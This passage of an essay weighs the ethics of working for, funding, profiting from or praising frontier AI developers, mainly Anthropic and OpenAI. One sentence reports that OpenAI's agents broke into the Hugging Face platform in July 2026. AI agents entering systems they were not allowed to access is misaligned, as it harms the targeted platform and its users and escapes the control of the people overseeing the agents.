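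Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying the alignment of the newest models and giving credible warnings of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He believes these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

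In his footnotes, though, Carlsmith gives reasons to distrust this thought experiment. We would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and some of them might be doing valuable safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple its business. That caution considerably reduces the benefit we can expect, because the most valuable things a careful company could do, such as stopping, are also among the most expensive. The remaining benefit comes mostly from the research and good practice that it can afford. That may still outweigh the harm, but by a much smaller margin.

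Carlsmith then says that Anthropic's overall effect isn't decisive for him, provided that his own work there does good. This is reasonable, since a good doctor can improve a bad prison. But he concedes in a footnote that, to a first approximation, anyone who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. So if Anthropic does more harm than good, he should presume that he does too, until he can show that his work is an exception.

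Carlsmith himself raises the main objection to the claim that his work reduces harm: most of the danger comes from models that disobey their spec, so a better spec wouldn't help much. He answers that a model could also cause a disaster by obeying a badly written spec. He expects the spec to matter for other dangers too, including people misusing AI to seize power, and thinks the work suits him unusually well. These are reasonable answers, but he doesn't consider that a better-behaved Claude would also be easier to sell, which would help Anthropic stay in a race he thinks is too dangerous to run.

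Carlsmith writes that even if a job at a harmful institution has good results, we can still ask whether moral rules allow it. He doesn't try to settle this in the post, but appeals to a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows who do safety work at AI companies are acting rightly. He claims only that, if this intuition is reliable, it isn't enough for a critic to say that Anthropic does more harm than good and that nobody should work at such places.

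Carlsmith's conclusion is modest and probably justified, but it doesn't show that his own role is permissible. Intuitions about people we know and like aren't very good evidence, since most of us would hesitate to condemn a friend. Suppose an engineer joins the team that makes Claude more powerful so that managers will listen when she talks about safety. She may do more good overall than a researcher who only studies alignment, but she does it by personally building something she thinks nobody should build. Carlsmith's argument about results applies equally to her and to him, so he needs a further principle to treat the two cases differently.

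One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Carlsmith's post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored the option of opposing the company, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. Carlsmith hadn't entirely ignored the option of opposition, since he wrote that he supports a global halt until we know far more about safety, that people shouldn't bet everything on getting one, and that staff inside the companies can help to bring it about. But he declined to explain how he had compared the job with other work he might do, which would be the most important part of the answer.

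Carlsmith says he would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if its rules or social pressures kept him from writing as freely as he wants to. If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hopes he would "simply admit that I messed up" and resign. In a footnote he adds that if he does leave, the most likely reason is that he found something better to do, not the ethics of working there.

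These conditions mostly concern his own situation. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would, but he names no event that would show that the time had come. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked him to name one, and quoted Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had also moved to Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies would stop too or just laugh. That is sensible to ask, but the signs will probably be unclear for a long time, and anyone who expects other companies to carry on will never stop.

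Carlsmith would also have to judge from inside the company whether he was keeping to his own conditions. He acknowledges that the job could distort his views and that he would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and he planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with him. That helps, but he might do better to let one of them decide when he has broken his conditions.

### What a harm reducer has to show

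Jim, the doctor and Carlsmith suggest that a person who takes part in order to reduce harm should be able to show four things:

- her work averts substantially more harm than it adds
- she has no cleaner way to do about as much good
- the principal really does behave differently because of her
- she has set limits on what she will do, whatever the benefits

Suppose a safety researcher joins the developer from the investor's example, whose next model adds 8.2 million expected deaths. She thinks her work has a one-in-10,000 chance of removing that extra danger, so it prevents 820 expected deaths. But her work also makes the model easier to sell and lets the company release it sooner, which adds 300. On these invented figures, she prevents 520 more expected deaths than she causes. If she has overrated her chance of success by a factor of three, however, she prevents only about 273 and causes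 slightly more than she prevents. Most people overrate themselves by an amount they can't measure, which is a practical reason to follow Hill and require that the evil prevented be substantially greater than the evil done.

Whether she could do her work with less complicity depends on what the work is. If she needs to study the company's unreleased models, she may have to work there, though Zarkesh says that Anthropic recently let in outside evaluators, and she might join them instead. If she could do her research at a university, she should probably do it there.

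She can find out whether she would have a real effect by asking for an example of a release that safety staff delayed or changed against the sales team's wishes. Zarkesh also says that Anthropic delayed its next big training run, but we can't tell from that whether its safety staff were the reason. If nobody can give her an example, she may be in the position of Shue's prison doctor.

Her limits should be specific, such as never signing a safety report she believes is misleading and never moving to a team that makes the models more capable. She should write them down before she starts, because a request to break them will probably come from a colleague she likes, when the company is short-staffed.

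The worried donor, who gave an AI developer $1 million with no restrictions, has a harder time justifying her part. She may be right that the careful company's lead makes everyone safer, but she could try to reduce harm without funding a developer, for example by paying for independent testing or a campaign for safety laws. She also can't say that only she is qualified for the job. The company can accept her advice with the donation and ignore it once it has spent the money. And since she isn't there when managers decide how to use the money, she can't refuse to take part in particular decisions. Lepora and Goodin also consider how often someone contributes, which counts in the donor's favour because she gave only once, although she can't take the money back.

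A donor could do better by paying only for work that meets the four tests, such as a safety project whose results the company must publish. She would then be reducing harm in much the same way as the researcher, but she couldn't use that defence to justify giving money that trains the next model.

### What a justified supporter still owes

Even if the researcher passes all four tests, she may still owe something to the people her company endangers. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, lists the feelings that philosophers have prescribed for someone with dirty hands, including guilt, anguish and remorse. Williams asked only for disquiet. He argued elsewhere that politicians who hate doing something nasty when it is necessary are the most likely to avoid it when it isn't. That gives the rest of us a reason to want the researcher to feel uneasy, even if she has done nothing to deserve it,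 because if she stops minding, she may not notice when her work is no longer justified.

Walzer didn't think feeling bad was enough. He was suspicious of the politician who sends men to their deaths and tells us how much it hurts him, because such a man decides for himself how much he should suffer, and nobody can check whether he does. Walzer thought that a person with dirty hands should face a definite penalty, and that his hands could be clean again once he had undergone it. He took the idea partly from a play by Albert Camus about assassins who accept execution for their crime. But he admitted that people who break moral rules for the public good usually go unpunished.

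The researcher can at least be open about what she is doing. Walzer's good politician doesn't pretend his hands are clean, and Carlsmith didn't either. He published his estimate of the danger and his disagreements with the company before he started work. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his job, but he can publish his other views on AI without its approval. He doesn't think he has a duty to speak out every time he disagrees with the company, which seems fair, since that would leave little time for other work. But it would be different if he kept quiet about a danger the public didn't know of.

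She also owes some kind of repair. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. Lepora and Millum say the doctor should secretly record evidence of torture and pass it to investigators as soon as she can. An AI researcher can keep honest records of failed tests, give evidence to regulators, and press for laws that would bind her own employer. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* urged staff who shared Carlsmith's views to ask Anthropic's policy team why its lobbying didn't reflect them.

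Garcia Gibson reports that the philosopher Terrance McConnell would allow lesser evils under blackmail only if we could compensate the victims afterwards. Garcia Gibson thinks this is too strict, since a large enough number of lives could outweigh the need for compensation. But nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, so the researcher can't put off making amends until she knows the outcome.

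## What do investors and those who profit owe?

A safety researcher can refuse to sign a misleading report, but a funder usually learns what a company did with her money only after the company has spent it. Some funders have tried to solve this by asking for a say in the company's decisions. Others have expected no say and planned to spend their profits on making AI safer.

### A board seat for $30 million

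In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had first approached it about funding for safety research. According to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant that OpenAI could spend as it liked. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

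Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. It had passed up a grant that paid only for safety research, the easiest kind to defend, to gain influence. It also set itself a fair test, which was whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for work on alignment and policy. In early 2018 OpenAI listed him as one of four directors. Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Someone else remembered hearing that the board seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements kept them secret, so outsiders can't check the claim.

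One defender of the grant pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on alignment over four years. The promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. A critic noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow roughly 300-fold in four years, making a fifth of the 2023 amount less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount. OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power in May 2024.

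Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was a director when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The board could legally remove him, but it couldn't make the staff or the investors accept its decision. The grant therefore gave Open Philanthropy several years of access but no lasting control.

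The influence that came with the seat can justify a gift, but it also gave Karnofsky more responsibility, because a director shares in running the company. If OpenAI acted wrongly while he was on the board, he would have been closer to a principal wrongdoer than an ordinary donor would have been, unless he had opposed the wrong.

The grant may have done harm by speeding OpenAI up. Moskovitz saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit company sooner. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI down, and doubted that it had sped AI up.

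A critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of winning. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, it had a 63 per cent chance of at least one win, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have raised this to 73 per cent. If it could afford 1,000 draws, it was almost certain to win without the grant. OpenAI's first backers had spoken of giving up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that they would have paid.

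Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from Open Philanthropy, most obviously the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together. Few other donors could have given OpenAI that approval, even if they could have replaced the money.

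Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also let OpenAI staff review the announcement before publication. Disclosing such ties helps readers decide how far to trust a judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement independent.

### Anthropic's first backers

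Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the first to invest in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX put in about $500 million roughly a year later, but its shares carried no votes.

Tallinn doesn't claim to have steered the company. He thinks Dario Amodei and the other founders wanted early investors who wouldn't let the pursuit of profit dominate their strategy. If so, these backers mostly gave the founders freedom. That freedom is valuable if the founders use it well, but an investor who provides it can't also claim to have kept them in check.

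That freedom has lasted because the founders still hold just over half the votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that they will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust that appoints most of the board looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. An early investor who now thinks the company has become reckless can sell, give away the proceeds or complain in public, but probably can't make it change course.

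Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, a spokesperson told the New York Times (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The non-profit's identity is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds anything that would constrain Anthropic.

### Tallinn and Dai

Tallinn explained his approach in an online discussion about Anthropic's history. People often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. He summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and gave three reasons for it:

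- Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the worlds where he stayed out, he thinks, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start.
- The richer he is, the more he can give away.
- His donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would be worth most.

The third reason is that the investment could act as insurance. Suppose $100 million of shares would still be worth $100 million if AI progressed slowly, but $1 billion if it progressed fast. Government bonds would pay about the same either way. The shares would provide more money if AI progressed fast, which is when more safety research would be needed.

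Tallinn admitted that this insurance might fail, because before the listing he couldn't easily sell his stake, and if AI advanced very quickly he might not be able to sell in time. His main grant-making programme gave away $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he said its public list left out about half of his giving.

Tallinn still called the criticism fair if it was aimed at the policy that he and similar investors follow. Wei Dai had mentioned turning down a chance to invest, and Tallinn took him to be criticizing that policy.

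Dai replied that he wasn't. He finds the theories that link one person's choice to other people's too confusing to apply, and relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He had declined because he didn't want to endorse the company, add to the danger himself or become biased. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing him, but thought the two of them were similar enough for the policy argument to apply. Dai suspected they weren't, so Tallinn conceded more to that argument than Dai had asked him to.

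Tallinn agreed with Dai that signalling approval was a serious worry. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. But it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors with the right values helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If so, his investment helped the company in a way that a venture capital firm's could not have.

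A critic in the same discussion suggested that worried investors could have agreed not to help another developer get started. Failing that, the critic said, Tallinn could publish his doubts about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering jobs there would know what to watch for. Publishing his doubts would require little of him and would partly answer Dai's objection about approval. An investor who won't do it, perhaps because the founders might then turn down his money, has reason to think that his reputation is part of what they want.

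Someone who wants the insurance can now buy it while supporting Anthropic less directly. Tallinn's money went to the company, but a person who buys existing shares on the stock exchange pays whoever is selling them. She still helps a little, since a high share price makes it easier for the company to raise money and pay its staff.

### Keeping what a wrong brought you

If someone gives you a bicycle and you later learn that he stole it, you should return it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt argued more generally that someone who gains from an injustice through no fault of her own can still owe something to its victims. He thought that if you sincerely condemn a wrong, you can't be content to keep the advantages it brought you.

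A duty to victims for everyone who profits from wrongdoing may ask too much. If vandals smash the windows in your street, the local glazier will profit, but few of us would say that he owes his profits to the people whose windows he mends. Christian Barry and David Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016) that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. Keeping a stolen bicycle, even one you received innocently, sustains the harm to its owner, but the glazier doesn't sustain the damage by keeping his profits.

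Suppose a cleaner at an AI company received shares as part of her pay, without knowing that anyone thought its products dangerous, and the company is in fact taking unjustified risks. On Butt's view, she should be uneasy about keeping the shares once she learns this. Barry and Wiens would ask whether keeping them helps the danger to continue. It probably helps only slightly. Workers' willingness to hold shares lets the company save cash, but if she sold hers, somebody else would own them. So on Barry and Wiens's account, she could probably keep them.

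The investors and engineers in this debate knowingly helped, so they aren't innocent beneficiaries, and what they owe isn't limited to their profit. A man who earns £20 by driving a burglar to a house may owe the owner far more than £20, and he still owes it if the burglar never pays him. Giving away their profits therefore resolves only whether they may keep the money, not what else they should do.

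Whether donating can remove the original fault depends partly on when the person decided to give. Tallinn already planned to donate when he invested, so the expected good of his donations can count towards justifying the investment. If someone decides to donate years later, the gift can't help justify her investment because it wasn't part of her original choice, though she may still repair some of the damage.

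AI is an unusually good case for repair, because the people endangered by a developer are the same people whom a successful safety project would protect. By contrast, a polluter who poisons one town and builds a hospital in another helps different people from those he harmed. The investor whose $10 million added 410 expected deaths could in principle make up for them by donating enough to lower the chance of human extinction by one in 20 million. But nobody can measure so small a change, and she can't be sure that a project she funds makes things safer at all. So although she has a strong reason to give, she has only a weak basis for concluding that her donation has made up for the risk she added.

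### Jacob Coxon's shares

Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI for about three years, then at Anthropic for four months. He left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, but he still owns a stake in OpenAI. On 9 November 2026, two months after his resignation, he spoke at Stanford University with the political scientist Robert Reich, who asked why he hadn't given up the stake. "I like money, bro," he answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that he would donate the stake if he thought that doing so "would change anything".

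People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any, according to The Standard.

Calling it blood money suggests that he accepts something like Butt's view, and it is hard to call it that sincerely while keeping it because one likes money. He was right that a donation wouldn't undo three years of work on OpenAI's models, but it could pay for work that is needed now, so his claim that it would change nothing seems false unless safety groups are useless.

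Reich's point was about credibility. Coxon's shares don't make his warnings less likely to be true, and in one way they support them, because the restrictions he is calling for would probably make him poorer. But listeners may reasonably ask how bad he really thinks the company is, as they would with an anti-smoking campaigner who lived on tobacco dividends.

Handing the shares back would have ended his financial interest in OpenAI, but their value would have gone to the company's other owners. Selling the shares and giving away the money does more good. He probably can't sell them easily until OpenAI lists, which it may do in 2027, and until then he will keep a financial interest in the company he wants to slow down. He could reduce that interest by making the gift legally binding now. He also hopes to work for a non-profit, perhaps in safety research, so he should choose recipients that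 won't employ him.

Some people who have stayed in the industry defend keeping their shares. An Anthropic employee commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* said that his equity didn't affect his decisions much, and that being able to direct the money to good ends was worth the conflict of interest. He had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably committing all of it to donations, mainly as a signal to others, though this would also be a safeguard in case he was wrong about its influence on him. An irrevocable gift doesn't remove every conflict, since a donor who wants his favourite charity to get more money still benefits when the share price rises.

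### Where the money is going

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that pledged share was worth about $38 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At the listing price it was worth $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for other gifts linked to the company. The founders can withdraw their promises, according to Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

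| Source of money | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders may change their minds |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The fund is meant to spread AI's benefits widely, so safety groups may get little of it |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Staff may not follow through |
| Anthropic's matching of staff gifts | $53 billion | It depends on the share price and on what staff give |

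Little of this money has arrived yet. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. TechCrunch's interviews suggest the money will probably go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and OpenAI has since postponed.

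Some of the groups in line for this money investigate AI companies. For instance, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in two outside groups, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds with a $36 million grant. People worry about such gifts for at least three reasons, and addressing one concern can make another worse.

### Taint, dependence and silence

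A charity that accepts Anthropic shares isn't holding anyone else's property, though some people think the money itself is tainted. Stolen money has to go back to its owner, and after FTX collapsed, charities had to return grants from its foundation, but Anthropic's shares have no other rightful owner. Refusing the shares wouldn't make AI any safer either, since the donor could spend the money on themselves.

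A gift can still do harm if it improves the donor's reputation. Anonymous giving would prevent that, but then the public couldn't tell who was paying the groups that judge AI companies. It would be better for a group to publish the donor's name in its accounts but not praise the donor for giving.

Financial dependence is a more serious problem. Suppose a group that tests AI models spends $10 million a year, and $6 million comes from Anthropic staff who each give a fixed number of shares. The group reports that Anthropic should delay its next model, and the share price drops by 20 per cent. The group loses $1.2 million in annual funding, although every donor kept their promise and nobody tried to punish the group.

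Stan argues more broadly that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value those companies. Tallinn expects his shares to provide the most money when safety work is most needed, which may be true if AI advances fast and profitably. But if a disaster wrecked the share price, the money would disappear just when people wanted an investigation. Charities can reduce this risk by selling donated shares as soon as they receive them and by asking for several years' funding in advance.

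Silence is harder to detect, because nobody can count the reports that people decided not to write. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors don't have to ask for silence, because if they fund groups whose work suits Anthropic, those groups will grow and the others will shrink. On this view, a recipient has lost its independence once funding weakens its ability to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if it currently has none. The post compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs.

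The post predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that call for binding limits on developers will grow more slowly than the rest. By its own account, it will have been wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and safety groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. Governments and older foundations have begun to fund the field, which could bring that about.

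Slow growth alone wouldn't prove capture, since donors might think a group does poor work. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she is right. But Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, published her accusation along with a disclosure of its funding, which is some evidence against capture.

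Organizations differ on whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests how dangerous AI models are, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other gifts to stay impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. The publisher of Transformer refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on such gifts in March 2026.

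Whether a group should accept donations from Anthropic's staff depends on the work it does. A group that certifies Anthropic's models shouldn't, just as a health inspector shouldn't take tips from restaurants, however honest she is. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version, has pointed out that its employees could be a major source of donations for the groups that might do the reviewing. A university team that studies how models work could accept such gifts more safely, provided it has other funders too.

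Groups that campaign for strict regulation perhaps risk the least by accepting donations from a developer's staff, because someone who funds a campaign to restrict his own employer is unlikely to be trying to ease his conscience. These groups are also unlikely to receive much money from such donors. An employee who wants his donation to make up for some of the danger should therefore consider giving to people who think his company should stop.

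*Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post, warns that charities may start pitching to Anthropic's staff directly, and that some may be dishonest to raise more. A charity director hoping for a large donation may soften criticism of the donor's employer, even if the donor would have welcomed it. Donors could instead put their money in a shared fund and let people with no AI shares decide who gets it. Coefficient Giving offers shared funds, but it already controls a large part of the money for AI safety, and its founders invested in Anthropic. It has asked other funders to enter the field and "correct our blind spots".

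A group that adopts strict rules alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If METR refuses gifts that a rival evaluator accepts, the rival can hire more people, and companies may come to prefer it. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that good intentions will struggle against competition unless the whole industry is accountable. A law could require developers to pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators. The companies would still pay for the evaluations, but no evaluator would have to please them.

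## Can praise, endorsement or silence be complicity?

AI companies want positive reports from independent evaluators because customers, investors and politicians believe them. They value praise from well-known scientists and careers advisers for the same reason. Praise takes little effort to give, but it can bring a developer staff, money and political trust. Critics who keep quiet may also help the developer.

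English judges have treated enthusiasm as a form of help. In 1949 the American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins was allowed into Britain on condition that he did no work, paid or unpaid. Herbert Wilcox, who owned the magazine *Jazz Illustrated*, met him at the airport, bought a ticket for a concert where Hawkins played, and praised the performance in print. In *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951), the court upheld Wilcox's conviction for aiding the offence, and the Lord Chief Justice remarked that if Wilcox had booed, that might have been some evidence in his favour.

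Hawkins would presumably have played without Wilcox in the audience, and the article came out after the concert, so it could only have encouraged later ones. Gregory Mellema's distinction between enabling, facilitating and condoning harm helps classify what Wilcox did. Roughly, you enable a harm if it wouldn't have happened without you, and you facilitate it if you only make it easier or more likely. You condone it if you know about it and treat it as acceptable, even long after it is over.

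Praise for an AI developer rarely enables anything. A famous scientist might enable a company to start by vouching for its unknown founders to the only investor willing to listen, but one more compliment to Anthropic makes recruiting slightly easier at most. Condoning doesn't depend on such effects. Suppose a professor thinks a company has released a model recklessly, but she speaks at the launch party and congratulates everyone. She condones the release by treating something she believes is seriously wrong as a reason to celebrate.

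Lepora and Goodin would call the professor complicit only if her speech could affect what the company does. It probably could, because the people at the party will decide how to test the next model. If nobody they respect minds that they skipped some tests, they have less reason to run them next time.

Words also affect what people believe. The philosopher Cameron Boult has argued that there is an epistemic kind of complicity, in which one person shares responsibility for another's faulty beliefs. Suppose a doctor likes the man who makes a herbal remedy, and for that reason tells his patients that it works. Patients who believe him without asking for evidence are reasoning badly, but he is partly to blame, even if the remedy works.

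Similarly, a scientist who says that a developer has safety under control may lead a senator to believe it with only her reputation as evidence. If she tells the company's staff that they are the good guys, she may help them keep believing it, and Shaya Zarkesh thought this belief caused much of the damage at Anthropic. Listeners are responsible for their own beliefs too, and no speaker can prevent every misunderstanding. But a speaker should make some effort to prevent a misunderstanding that she can easily foresee and that would benefit her friends.

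### What listeners hear

People praise AI developers in at least three ways. They may praise a particular act, say a company is better than its rivals, or vouch for its safety.

After someone leaked a bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, said the company "deserves some credit" for offering a fairly reasonable safety bill, which was more than other frontier developers had offered. He added that it didn't deserve too much credit, because the bill was weaker in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, which legislators had already introduced. Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought even this was too generous. The bill would have overridden important state laws, and he wasn't sure it was better than nothing. But Bullock had praised a specific act without asking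 anyone to trust Anthropic in general, and readers could check his claim by comparing the two bills.

In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the seven companies it assessed, a C+, but gave none of them better than a D for planning to keep very powerful AI under control. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

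Evaluators sometimes vouch for safety, though usually in a limited way. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. That judgement applies to the models and evidence METR examined, and it wouldn't cover next year's models.

| Kind of praise | What the speaker claims | What a listener may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Praising an act (Bullock on the draft bill) | Anthropic proposed more than other developers had, though the bill is weaker than an existing one. | Anthropic wants strict regulation. |
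| Comparing companies (the AI Safety Index) | Anthropic did best of seven, and all seven did badly on the biggest danger. | Anthropic passed. |
| Vouching (METR on the risk report) | The risk is low, although the report's methods are open to question. | Anthropic is safe. |

Comparisons probably cause the most trouble, because they can be true and still mislead. If a friend asks whether a bridge is safe and you reply that it is the safest of the three, she will probably drive across it. If all three are about to collapse, you have let her down, because she needed to know whether to cross at all. Many people who ask about Anthropic have a similar question. A graduate deciding between an AI company and a university, for example, needs to know whether to work for an AI company. "Better than OpenAI" helps someone who has already decided to work for one of the two, but it doesn't help the graduate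 much.

A speaker can reduce the danger by putting the reservation in the same sentence as the praise, as Mowshowitz did, since people who quote the praise may leave out a later paragraph.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics issued *The MisAnthropic Statement*, three sentences urging the public not to trust the company's reputation. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that people could lose control of it or use it to gain too much power. They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gather power in the name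 of the greater good. A short introduction explains that they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said that it had "joined" a coalition. In its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, it said that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The inconsistency is small, but someone who read only the press release might think that the coalition had formed by itself, and the signatories were complaining about misleading presentation.

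The early signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Several moral philosophers besides Christopher Kutz signed, including Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. So did Nate Soares, whom Jaan Tallinn had consulted before investing in Anthropic.

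The charge about self-improvement has some support in Anthropic's filing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to prospective investors in private that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because the filing is public and contains 93 pages of risks. But Anthropic still presented self-improvement to investors as a strength, even though it described the danger honestly.

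When the signatories refer to pledges, they mainly mean the February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on safeguards, which dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic did drop that commitment, but "quietly" doesn't seem the right word for a change made by publishing a new policy. CAIS alleges that Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills in California and New York. The dispute over New York's RAISE bill gives this some support, but a company can object to a clause for good reasons as well as selfish ones.

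The signatories offer no evidence that safety branding wins over investors, and there are reasons to doubt that it matters much to them. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in one quarter, which would interest investors even if the company had no reputation for safety. Its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price the day after the statement appeared. Most buyers had probably already made up their minds, so this isn't a clean test, but it hardly suggests that they were paying for the company's reputation.

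The charge is much more plausible when praise influences people's decisions to join the staff. According to Jacob Coxon, colleagues who worried about AI joined because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. A programmer who fears a catastrophe has little reason to choose Anthropic over a better-paid job elsewhere unless she believes something like that. If scientists and charities have encouraged her to believe it on poor evidence, they share some responsibility for her choice.

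### Replies and objections

Anthropic didn't immediately answer The National's request for comment, so its best defence comes from earlier exchanges. When Coxon accused the company in September of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson told City AM that it had always been open about the risks, and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

Dario Amodei gave a fuller answer to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI laws who had listed his complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied with a list of things the company had done, including supporting California's safety law SB 53, filtering biology questions very strictly, delaying the release of the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Department of War (formerly Defense) over the use of its models. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a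 lot by doing these things, although he thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases. The list is good evidence that the company's concern for safety is more than branding, since a company that just wanted to look careful could have given up less. But a company can make these sacrifices and still be racing towards a technology it considers dangerous, so the list doesn't refute that charge.

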